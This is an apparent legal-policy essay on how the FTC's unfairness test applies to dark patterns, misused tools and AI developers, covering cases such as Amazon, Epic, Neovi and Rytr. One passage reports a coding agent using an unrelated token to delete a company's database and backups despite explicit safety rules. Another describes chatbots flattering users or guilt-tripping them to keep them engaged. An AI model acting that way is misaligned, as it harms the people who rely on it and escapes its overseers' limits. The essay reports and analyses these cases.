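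A company policy of releasing an AI capability only with "reasonable safeguards" has the same flaw as the order that the Eleventh Circuit threw out in *LabMD*, because two qualified engineers could disagree about whether the company had followed the policy. The clause on pausing Nomad's systems is a better model for release rules because it names a measure, allows an exception where the measure is impossible, and requires a particular executive to defend the exception under oath.

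## How has the test been used against manipulative design?

Regulators use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. When such a design injures customers, they have usually pressed the button themselves, so the company can argue that they chose the result. In the data-security cases, by contrast, hackers did the damage and the customers had done nothing.

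Dark-pattern cases therefore depend on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm. A misleading screen can obstruct free decision-making in a way that lets the FTC intervene, for example when customers don't know that a tap costs money and so spend it without choosing to.

### Apple, Google and the hidden window

Many children's games on Apple's phones and tablets sold virtual goods during play for $0.99 to $99.99, and Apple kept 30 percent. When a child tried to buy something, a box asked for the parent's iTunes password, with no explanation that entering it approved the purchase and also let the child buy anything else for the next fifteen minutes. In a 2014 Federal Register notice, the FTC alleged that at least tens of thousands of parents had complained of unauthorised charges totalling millions of dollars, including one bill of $2,600.

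In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to get the account holder's "express, informed consent" before charging for in-app purchases. It could keep the fifteen-minute window in which further purchases needed no password, as long as it told parents about it. Google settled a similar case that September for at least $19 million in refunds. Google had at first charged for in-app purchases without asking for a password, and when it later required one, entering it opened a thirty-minute window.

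### The ruling against Amazon

Amazon fought the FTC, and in April 2016 Judge John Coughenour of the federal court in Seattle ruled against Amazon without a trial. Games in Amazon's store invited children to spend imaginary currency such as a "boatload of doughnuts", and Amazon charged their parents real money. The FTC published the passages of the ruling it considered most important, which cover each element of the unfairness test.

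Amazon argued that its customers had suffered no injury because it gave refunds freely. Coughenour replied that this "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury". Many customers had probably never noticed the charges, and those who did had to spend time getting their money back, which he counted as a further injury. Amazon's stated policy was that in-app purchases were final, and he noted that 1,573 customers had asked for refunds and not received them, according to Carrier Management (2016).

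Amazon argued that the harm was avoidable because a reasonable customer would have noticed the risk. But most people did not know that in-app purchases existed when Amazon introduced them, and the store labelled the games "FREE". The words "In-App Purchasing" appeared on the screen in smaller type, and nothing about their colour or style showed that they linked to an explanation. Entering a password did not amount to consent either. The Press Herald quoted the judge's view that a customer linking her account to a new device "would not assume she was authorizing unforeseen charges".

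Amazon claimed that customers benefited from a smooth experience with few interruptions. Coughenour was willing to accept that customers like this, but he found it "not incompatible" with asking permission. A clear notice at the start might even have been smoother than Amazon's password prompts, which appeared somewhat unpredictably.

Truth on the Market's *FTC v Amazon* (2016) says Judge Coughenour "very wrongly" refused to count good design as a benefit. That is a little unfair, because he assumed the benefit was real and then asked whether Amazon had to give it up to get consent. Still, showing that a smooth design can coexist with a clear notice does not establish how many customers the notice would annoy.

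Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Judge Rules That Amazon Unfairly Billed Parents for Their Kids’ In-App Purchases* reports that Judge Coughenour refused the FTC's request for a permanent injunction because he saw no real danger that Amazon would repeat the unfair billing.

### One design choice or the whole product?

The FTC's commissioners disagreed over the Apple settlement because Section 5(n) leaves open how to define the "practice" whose injury is weighed against its benefits. The practice could be Apple's failure to mention the window, the window itself, or the whole system of devices and shops of which the window was a small part.

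Commissioner Joshua Wright, an economist, dissented. He pointed out that customers had downloaded 50 billion apps, so even 200,000 complaints would amount to four per million downloads. He also supposed that unauthorised purchases were worth ten times the settlement, or $325 million. That would be about 0.08 percent of Apple's mobile device sales over five years and 4.6 percent of its App Store sales. He thought device sales were relevant because people buy a phone partly for its apps and uncluttered screen.

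Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill replied that a company with a vast number of customers may not injure many of them just because they are a small percentage of the total. They also objected to Wright's claim that an injury is substantial only if it is large compared with the benefits. They said this brought the third element of the test, the weighing of benefits against injury, into the first. They described the practice as Apple's failure to tell customers about the window, which had hardly any benefits and which Apple could have fixed with "a few words on an existing prompt".

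Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen, who joined the majority, objected to comparing the injury from a missing notice with the benefits of all Apple's products. She argued that this comparison implies those benefits depend on leaving the notice out.

Wright answered that she had missed the point. He did not claim that phones would disappear if Apple added a sentence. His argument was that every customer would see the extra sentence, including the great majority who had never had a problem, and that a small annoyance to all of them could outweigh a larger harm to a few. He set out a break-even calculation. Let *a* be the share of customers who make unwanted purchases, *t* the value of the time each spends getting a refund, and *Y* the annoyance of the notice to everyone else. The notice does more good than harm only if

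a × t > (1 − a) × Y

Wright set *t* at $11.95, about half an hour's average pay, and used the comparison with device sales to set *a* at 0.08 percent. On those figures, the notice is a mistake if it causes each remaining customer more than about one cent's worth of inconvenience per transaction.

The result depends almost entirely on setting *a* at 0.08 percent. Wright's own comparison with App Store sales would put *a* at 4.6 percent, which raises the break-even annoyance to about 58 cents, and few people would pay that much to avoid reading one sentence. The share would presumably be higher still among parents whose children played these games, the people the FTC was trying to protect. Wright's formula also assumes that everyone who was overcharged noticed and got a refund. His stronger criticism was that FTC staff had not surveyed customers or tested how they reacted to different notices.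 The majority thought a study unnecessary because the burden of the notice was so small.

Coughenour's ruling shows how much the test's result can depend on how the practice is described. He defined Amazon's unfair practice as "all in-app charges made by account users without express, informed authorization", according to the ABA Journal's *Judge says Amazon must refund parents for in-app purchases made by children*. It is hard to think of anyone who benefits from being charged without permission. If he had defined the practice as "offering one-tap purchases", the benefits would have been obvious.

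Both sides can abuse this freedom. A regulator can hide any product's benefits by describing it as a "failure" to add some improvement, and a company can make the injury look trivial by pointing to its whole business. Ohlhausen's approach suggests a sensible rule of comparing the product as sold with the same product after a specific change, and counting only the injury the change would prevent and the benefits it would destroy. This fits the 1980 statement, under which the agency considers the costs of its remedy.

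An AI developer can apply the same rule to a release decision. If a filter would block most misuse of a model and hardly any legitimate work, the developer cannot justify omitting the filter by citing the model's other benefits. The model's full benefits count in the comparison only when the alternative is to withhold the model.

Wright also worried that the Apple case would punish companies for failing to foresee every flaw in a complicated product. Software firms normally release something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Ramirez and Brill said they did not expect companies "to anticipate all things that might go wrong". Apple had received more than ten thousand complaints by March 2011. It then changed when the password box appeared, but more than two and a half years later the box still did not mention the window. A developer that fixes problems promptly therefore has no reason to fear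 the case. But a developer whose product could do serious damage before anyone complains cannot take reassurance from it, since Apple could at least refund its customers.

### Epic Games: one button and a million complaints

Epic Games makes *Fortnite*, a generally free game with more than 400 million users that sells costumes and dance moves. According to the FTC, the game's buttons were so confusing and inconsistent that players could buy something by accident while waking the game from sleep mode, waiting for it to load or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could buy the game's currency without any action by the cardholder. The agency alleged that Epic ignored more than a million complaints and used internal testing to make its cancel and refund features harder to find. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies, which cut them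 off from everything they had bought.

The FTC announced a settlement with Epic in December 2022 and finalised the order in 2023. Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds and to stop charging players through dark patterns or locking their accounts over disputed charges. This money can be credited to the unfairness test. *Two Epic Cases From the FTC* notes that both counts in the billing complaint, for charging without consent and for locking accounts, alleged unfairness.

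The Epic complaint goes further than the one against Apple, which concerned a missing sentence. The FTC alleged that Epic tested its design and kept the version that customers found harder to use. Such tests bear on whether customers could reasonably have avoided the harm, because a company that has measured how often people fail to find the cancel option can hardly argue that it was easy to find. But Epic settled, so no judge examined the evidence.

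A separate complaint against Epic is closer to the problems of chatbots. *Fortnite* matched children and teenagers with strangers, with live voice and text chat on by default. The FTC alleged that this was unfair because children had encountered bullying, threats, harassment and traumatic subjects such as suicide. As early as 2017, employees had urged Epic to turn voice chat off by default. Epic later added an off switch but, according to the FTC, made it hard to find. The alleged injury was not financial, and the FTC did not accept that the off switch made it avoidable. The $275 million Epic paid in this case was a penalty under children's privacy law, not for the unfair default.

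### The Prime settlement and the cancellation rule

The FTC's largest dark-pattern settlement relied much less on the unfairness test. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over Prime, its subscription service. The FTC estimated that 35 million consumers had joined without meaning to or had trouble leaving. At checkout, some shoppers could decline Prime only by clicking a link such as "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". To leave, members had to confirm their decision on three pages in a row, in a process that Amazon called "Iliad".

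The FTC sued under both the FTC Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). ROSCA covers online sales in which a customer's silence counts as agreement to keep paying. It requires the seller to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. A violation doesn't depend on whether the injury was substantial or whether the design had benefits.

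Eight days before the settlement, Judge John Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com* (2025) that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. He could decide this from the order of the pages, but he left it to a jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. He also agreed with Amazon that the FTC Act claim could not survive without the ROSCA claim about consent. The parties settled on the second day of the trial. Alston & Bird (2025) attributes the settlement's $1 billion penalty to the alleged ROSCA violations, and the remaining $1.5 billion was for refunds.

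In October 2024 the FTC also adopted a general "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining it. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in July 2025 (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025) because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives that the law requires for rules with large economic effects. The judges did not decide whether a difficult cancellation process is unfair, so the FTC must still argue that point company by company, or rely on ROSCA.

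### How strongly does design affect choice?

The legal argument assumes that a screen's design can defeat a person's choice, and experiments support that assumption. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), recruited just under 2,000 American adults for what looked like a privacy survey, then offered them an identity-theft protection plan with a monthly fee after a free period. The participants believed the offer was real.

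People in the control group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and about 11 percent accepted. A second group saw a mild dark pattern. Its first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", so refusing took more steps, and people who refused had to pick a reason. About 26 percent accepted. A third group saw an aggressive version that made anyone who tried to refuse wait through several pages about the dangers of identity theft, and about 42 percent accepted. Raising the price of the plan had little effect on acceptance.

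If the groups were otherwise alike, roughly three in five of those who accepted under the mild design would have refused a plain offer. The mild design is more worrying for regulators because it more than doubled sign-ups without making participants noticeably angrier, so a company using it might receive few complaints. It also worked better on people with less education. The aggressive design did annoy people, which suggests that many noticed the pressure, but it still produced the most sign-ups.

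The experiment measured a single decision about a subscription, which is very different from months of conversation with a chatbot. But an AI developer could copy its method by showing similar people two versions of a product and counting how many end up with something they would have turned down.

### From buttons to conversation

A chatbot can manipulate its users without misleading buttons, for example by flattering them, telling them that it missed them, or asking a new question whenever they try to leave. To measure such behaviour, Esben Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts for *DarkBench* (2025), intended to draw out six kinds of conduct. These include flattery, claims to have human feelings, attempts to build a friendship that keeps the user coming back, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to rewrite. They tested fourteen models from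 five companies and used other language models to judge the answers.

The judges in *DarkBench* found a dark pattern in 48 percent of cases on average. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 percent, and flattery was the least common, at 13 percent. The models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The categories are also broader than the law's. One of the six is producing harmful content, and a garbled summary may reflect a lack of ability rather than manipulation. The study recorded what the models wrote but did not measure whether it harmed anyone.

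Julian De Freitas and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined how popular companion apps, which people use mainly for friendship or romance, responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as fourteen times. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

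That finding matters for the third element because time spent is weak evidence of benefit if people stay out of annoyance, even though a company would naturally cite long conversations as proof that its customers value the product. Under the rule drawn from Ohlhausen's statement, the practice to weigh is the manipulative farewell rather than companionship in general, and the company could remove the farewell while still offering the companion.

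Flattery is harder to separate from the rest of a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, because it had become excessively agreeable. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. To remove flattery, developers have to retrain the model or change its instructions, which may also make it less warm or patient. But OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could compare the product with and without the change. A developer is better placed than the FTC to make that comparison, and can do so before release.

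Injury is likely to be the hardest element to prove. The 1980 statement ordinarily excludes emotional harm, so loneliness or hurt feelings would not usually be enough. A suicide attempt or a delusion that put someone in hospital would count as harm to health, but the FTC would have to show that the design caused it or was likely to. A user who paid for a subscription for months out of guilt would have lost money, the kind of injury the agency knows best.

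In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they tell users and parents. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. It can use what it learns in later cases, but it cannot find a practice unfair through the study itself. The FTC took almost four years to report on an earlier study of social media companies under the same power.

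### Would a warning be enough?

The commissioners who voted against Apple thought a short notice would fix the problem. A notice suited that case because the injury followed from a single act at a known moment, and a parent who read the notice could decline. But a chatbot's influence builds up over many conversations, with no obvious moment to refuse. Someone who has read that a chatbot tends to flatter still can't tell whether its praise of their business plan is flattery.

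California still requires warnings. Under a law that took effect in 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also repeat this reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. These warnings will help users who mistake the chatbot for a person, but they will do less for users who know it is software and feel attached to it anyway.

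Under the unfairness test, a warning will often be enough for adults. Beales's argument against overruling informed buyers of fast food applies here. An adult who chooses an affectionate companion, understands how it works and can leave easily has probably not suffered an unfair practice, even if friends think the choice unwise. The argument is much weaker when the product makes leaving difficult, because the seller has then created the obstacle. A warning on the first screen does not make the harm avoidable if the company manipulates people when they try to leave.

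For children's in-app purchases, the FTC looked for consent from the parent, not the child. Wright thought parents could protect themselves with "common sense and a modicum of diligence", and noted that Apple's settings let them switch off in-app purchases. This argument has some force for purchases, because a parent can check a bill, but much less for private conversations, which a parent may never see. The order on *Fortnite*'s chat required voice and text chat to stay off unless a parent, or a teenager old enough to decide, turns them on.

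Meta's August 2026 settlement with most states goes beyond consent. *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the states accused the company of designing Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. According to *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections* (Smalley, 2026), Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day, lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop showing them "likes" on their own posts. It must also offer young users a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. These terms change the product for everyone under 18, whether or not a child or parent would have heeded a warning.

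Reports of the settlement amount differ. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion, while The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) gives a rounder figure of $18 billion and adds that Meta will pay in full only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions. That condition addresses the risk that a company that makes its own product less absorbing will lose teenagers to its rivals.

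The Meta settlement is not a victory for the federal unfairness test. States brought the case, and the settlement ended a trial about whether Meta had hidden or played down the harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. That claim is closer to deception than to unfairness. The states also accused Meta of breaking the federal children's privacy law. No court weighed the harm of an endless feed against the pleasure and usefulness of social media.

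A developer that wants to rely on a warning can test it by showing it to only some users, as Luguri and Strahilevitz did with their sign-up screens, and comparing how often each group acts on bad advice or stays after trying to leave. If the two groups behave alike, the warning has not made the harm avoidable, and the developer needs to change the design.

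## Who is responsible when a general-purpose tool is misused?

A warning can only help the people who see it. If a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients whose records he steals may never have heard of the model or its developer. Many of the harms people fear from frontier models would happen this way, with one of the developer's customers injuring a stranger.

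Section 5(n) can protect these strangers, because it refers to injury to "consumers" and doesn't require them to be the company's own customers. The avoidability element is usually easy to satisfy, since they had no terms to read and no chance to refuse. Causation is harder to show. Wyndham could not escape responsibility by blaming the hackers, but they had attacked its own systems. A developer whose paying customer misuses the product can argue that the customer alone caused the harm.

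### Neovi: checks drawn on strangers' accounts

The leading case on this argument is *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, and the facts here come from Judge McKeown's (2010) opinion for the Ninth Circuit. Neovi ran a website called Qchex.com from 2000 to 2006. A user registered with a name and an e-mail address, then entered a bank account number, a payee and an amount. Qchex turned this into a valid check that needed no signature and delivered it by e-mail or post.

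Bank account numbers are easy to get, so fraudsters used the Qchex website to draw checks on other people's accounts. Over six years, Qchex froze more than 13,750 of its users' accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC. Consumers, banks and police complained in hundreds of letters and thousands of telephone calls.

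Qchex's president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning. It had a system for spotting unusual activity but made little use of it, and it took most of its other measures after a fraud had occurred. In 2005, after meeting banking officials, it introduced a better safeguard. It deposited between 3 and 20 cents in the user's bank account and asked the user to report the amount, which only someone with access to the account could do. But Qchex tested only one bank account per user, let existing users keep posting checks without the test, and did not apply it to e-mailed checks. The tests ended in April 2006, when the firm that processed the deposits cancelled its contract.

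### Why making fraud possible counted as causing it

Qchex argued that only its users created checks, because no check was created without their input. McKeown answered that on this logic a publisher does not create books, since authors supply the words. The users also needed Qchex's software to make the checks, so the same logic would absurdly imply that nobody had made them. More than one party can cause the same injury, and a business can be liable for contributing to someone else's fraud if its actions predictably led to the injury.

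The judges held Qchex liable for its own conduct in creating and delivering unverified checks, so the ruling doesn't make toolmakers liable for every crime committed with their tools. The judges took no position on whether the FTC Act covers aiding and abetting. The FTC did not have to prove that Qchex actually knew of the harm, but the judges stressed that the company had received many warnings and had "created and controlled" the system.

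The court did not need an exact count of fraudulent checks to find injury, because the share of money coming from frozen accounts was enough. Qchex objected that criminals already had the victims' bank details, so the victims would have had trouble anyway. McKeown replied that the possibility of someone else harming them was no defence, and doubted that the fraudsters could have used the details without Qchex. AI developers make a similar argument when they appeal to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. After *Neovi*, that argument is unlikely to excuse a developer whose model helped injure people. Marginal risk is still useful for deciding whether to release a model, because withholding the model prevents only the harm that would not have happened otherwise.

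Qchex also argued that victims could have recovered their money from their banks. The court rejected this for much the same reasons that Judge Coughenour later gave for rejecting Amazon's argument about refunds, and added that victims had lost the use of their money in the meantime. Victims could not have prevented the loss, because a fraudster could enter their account numbers even if they were not Qchex customers.

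The benefits of Qchex were slight. A law professor testified for the FTC that all large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely, and that people who received checks by e-mail had to buy special ink and paper to print them. Neovi replied only with a short declaration from one of its executives. The court upheld an order requiring Neovi to give up $535,358 in revenue and to stop creating or delivering checks without specified verification, so the company could stay in the business if it added that safeguard.

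Six weeks later, the Ninth Circuit also upheld a similar ruling against a payment processor in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells* (2010). The company had taken money from consumers' bank accounts while "knowing or consciously avoiding knowing" that the consumers had not agreed to it. A business that suspects fraud therefore does not escape liability by choosing not to investigate.

### Rytr: an AI tool for writing reviews

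Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, including ones for writing e-mails, blog posts and story plots. One function, which it offered from April 2021, wrote customer reviews after the user chose a tone and typed a few words. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, someone who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" received a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

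Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC counted 24 who had each generated more than 10,000, and 114 with more than 1,000 each. One had generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another had generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month.

The FTC made two claims against Rytr. The first used a theory from the law of deception called "means and instrumentalities", which dates from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that falsely labelled clothing as wool. The manufacturer had not deceived the shopkeepers who bought the clothing, because they knew the truth, but it had given them the means to deceive the public. The FTC alleged that Rytr had similarly given its subscribers the means to deceive people who read reviews.

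The second claim was unfairness. The FTC alleged that fake reviews would lead people to waste money and would take sales from honest businesses. Readers could not avoid this harm because the reviews looked real, and the tool had little or no legitimate use to outweigh it. Rytr settled and agreed never to offer a service for generating reviews.

### The dissents and the reversal

Two of the five commissioners voted against the case. One of them, Ferguson (2024), argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC had traditionally used the means-and-instrumentalities theory against people who supplied misleading sales material, or products with no honest purpose, such as "punch boards" for illegal lotteries. Rytr's tool, like a pencil or a word processor, could help someone write an honest review or a false one. He accepted that the supplier of such a product can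 be liable, but only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the recipient will use it to break the law.

Ferguson found the same principle in copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders that buyers could use to infringe copyright in television programmes, because the machines were also capable of substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because the company distributed it to promote infringement.

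Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, disputed the unfairness claim because the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the reviews. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits of a drafting aid. For example, a dog owner who read the draft about shampoo might remember that her own dog's shedding had got worse and write a more informative review.

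In December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement. It was acting on President Trump's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* follows the two dissents closely. On injury, the commissioners concluded that the 2024 complaint alleged no facts showing that the tool had harmed anyone or was likely to. They did not discuss avoidability, and did not need to after finding another element missing. On benefits, they thought the complaint contradicted itself, because it denied that the tool had any real legitimate use while describing how quickly the tool produced detailed reviews. They added that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

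The commissioners cited lack of knowledge as a reason for rejecting the means-and-instrumentalities claim, but not the unfairness claim. They accepted that Rytr's records showed heavy use, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews to deceive people. *Neovi* confirms that Section 5(n) does not require actual knowledge. Neither dissent discusses *Neovi*, nor does the 2025 order.

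### Was the original order justified?

The best argument for the original order is the volume of reviews, since no honest customer needs 83,000 reviews of moving companies. Holyoak herself acknowledged in a footnote that some of the heaviest users' drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". The tool also added details the user had not supplied, so a subscriber who posted a draft unchanged would almost certainly be posting something false. The FTC could act without proof that a shopper had been deceived, because likely injury is enough.

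Consumer groups supported the FTC's case against Rytr. Truth in Advertising (2024) told the agency that fake reviews, including those written by AI, had made markets less efficient, and quoted a former commissioner's view that they reward bad actors at the expense of honest companies. Industry groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the FTC was punishing Rytr for what others might do. The FTC (2024) replied by letter that the case was limited to its facts and did not make every review-writing service illegal.

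The dissenters still had a fair point about evidence. The FTC had seen the text of many drafts and could presumably have searched review sites for some of them. One confirmed match would have answered much of the dissenters' criticism.

The remedy is the hardest part of the original order to defend. A cap on the number of reviews would have stopped the subscribers who produced thousands, while leaving the tool available to someone who wanted help describing a hotel. Three consumer groups suggested that, in addition to the ban, Rytr should restrict output when a user was clearly trying to generate reviews in bulk. The FTC declined because it thought the ban was broad enough. It seems never to have compared the tool as sold with a version that had a limit, and its evidence supported a limit much better than a ban.

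After dropping the case, the FTC turned to the businesses that publish fake reviews. It sent companies letters warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus*. Another law firm, Parker Poe, warned in *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* that future commissioners may bring cases over conduct that today's commissioners tolerate. No judge ruled on Rytr, so the reversal shows how the present commissioners read the law, while *Neovi* remains a federal appeals court decision.

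### Rite Aid: the company that uses the tool

The FTC has less difficulty assigning responsibility when the company it is investigating used the technology itself. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, ran face recognition in hundreds of its shops to spot suspected shoplifters. Progressive Grocer reported that two outside companies helped it build a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of poor quality. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees wrongly accused customers of crimes.

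The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not trained its staff properly or tested the accuracy of its face recognition system. Shoppers could hardly avoid the harm because Rite Aid did not tell them that its cameras used face recognition and instructed employees not to reveal it, according to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. In December 2023 the company agreed to stop using face recognition for five years (Inside Privacy, *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*).

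Face recognition also has lawful uses, but that did not help Rite Aid, because the FTC objected to how the company had used the technology on its own customers, and there was evidence that it had gone wrong. The FTC did not need a theory of liability for supplying tools to others, because Rite Aid's own employees had acted on the false matches.

### Ferguson on AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, often with access to other software. When an agent does damage that nobody intended, companies sometimes say it has "gone rogue". Ferguson rejected that description at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he reasoned that if "someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. The FTC has since opened an investigation of several AI companies.

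According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), Ferguson also said in the speech that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, the audit trails showed that it had followed its instructions. He wanted to rely on the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

Brinsa argues that Ferguson's view of companies that use AI agents is consistent with his position on Rytr, though it may sound like a retreat. Brinsa is largely right. Ferguson thinks responsibility belongs to whoever directs a tool. He blamed Rytr's subscribers because Rytr had not told them to lie. A company that gives an agent a task is directing a tool, as the subscribers were, so it cannot blame the software.

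Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent does not follow its instructions. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a login problem. It found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and backups in about nine seconds, breaking explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it. Brinsa points out that the agent used only the access it had, and that the cloud provider's system did not ask for confirmation before deleting the data. These facts don't settle how to divide responsibility among PocketOS, the cloud provider, the maker of the coding tool, and Anthropic, whose model the tool used.

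Ferguson's reported remarks do not settle the question either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, writes that it remains unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would be legally responsible. She quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent might do something a person would be punished for, "and yet no one could be liable". One reason is that the main federal hacking law requires intent. The court in *Orkin* held that the unfairness test does not, so the test could cover some cases that the hacking law misses.

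Two proposals in Congress would make developers more responsible for misuse. Under the one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer that did not reasonably limit its models' ability to hack would be liable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The senators' approach is closer to the unfairness test, which permits some harm that would cost too much to prevent.

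### What separates Neovi from Rytr?

| | Neovi | Rytr |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Thousands of complaints from victims, banks and police | No example of a posted review |
| Knowledge | The president expected fraud, and the complaints confirmed it | Records of very heavy use, but no alleged complaints |
| Share of harmful use | Accounts frozen for fraud drew over half the money | Unknown |
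| Cheap precautions | Verify every bank account | Cap the number of reviews |

The commissioners who cancelled the Rytr order gave the most weight to evidence of harm. Such evidence also strengthens a finding that a company knew of the risk, because a company that keeps receiving complaints can hardly claim that the next injury was unpredictable.

The share of harmful use depends on which uses are counted. The FTC's 2024 majority looked only at Rytr's review function, whereas Holyoak considered all 43 functions. For a frontier model, the harmful share will probably be tiny however it is counted, but the number of victims may still be large. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 uses it for fraud, there are 1,000 fraudsters, each of whom may have many victims.

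The share of use that is harmful is more useful for choosing a precaution. Over half the money drawn through Qchex came from accounts it later froze, so verifying every user would have burdened relatively few honest customers for each fraudster it stopped. In the model example, an identity check on everyone would inconvenience 99,999 honest people for each fraudster. A limit that affects only suspicious patterns of use, such as thousands of near-identical requests, would burden honest users much less. A small share of harmful use is therefore a good reason for a developer to avoid blanket restrictions, but it doesn't excuse ignoring targeted ones that place little burden on the developer or honest users.

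### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests to it. The developer is in much the same position as Qchex, because the developer's system produces the output and the developer can refuse a request, suspend an account or add a filter.

On the day of release, such a developer looks more like Rytr, because it expects that someone will misuse the model but has no record of injuries. Under Ferguson's rule, that general expectation would probably not be enough to hold it responsible, although in *Neovi* the president's expectation of fraud counted against the company. As reports of abuse arrive, the developer looks more like Neovi and leaving the service unchanged becomes harder to justify, so it has to revisit its release decision. Because a frontier model has far greater benefits than Qchex did, the sensible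 response to most abuse will be to improve the safeguards rather than withdraw the model.

Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, suspend a criminal's access or recall the files.

The legal factors mostly favour a developer that publishes its model's weights. The developer no longer controls the model and rarely knows who will misuse it, and the model has many lawful uses. Sony could not control its video recorders after it sold them either, and the Supreme Court did not hold it liable for what buyers copied. *Wells* would cover a company that deliberately avoids learning about fraud, but a developer that publishes weights for other reasons is not doing that. A commissioner who agreed with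 the Rytr reversal would probably not act against the developer without strong evidence of harm.

Tying responsibility to control would give developers the wrong incentive when they decide what to release. A developer that keeps control of a model would bear more responsibility than one that gives control away, even though the second can do nothing if the model is misused. A better approach is to treat publishing the model as the practice being tested, and to judge it on what the developer knew at the time. The expected injury should then include misuse by people who have removed the safeguards, for as long as the files remain in circulation.

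The benefits of publishing a model's weights also count. People can adapt the model to their needs and keep sensitive data on their own machines, and smaller companies can build rival products on it, which helps competition. But if the developer could offer the same model as a hosted service, only the benefits that the service cannot provide justify publishing the weights.

A developer unsure whether to publish a model's weights can start with a hosted service, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring. This delays the benefits of open access, and the results will be incomplete because the service's filters may have stopped people from trying what they could do with an unrestricted copy.

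## Is the test already being used against AI developers?

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The complaint pleads all three elements of the unfairness test. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, and the FTC is investigating AI companies. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

### Two definitions of "unfair"

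Florida sued under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law. Two of the ten counts allege unfair practices, one alleges deception and one alleges "unconscionable" conduct. The other six are claims such as negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

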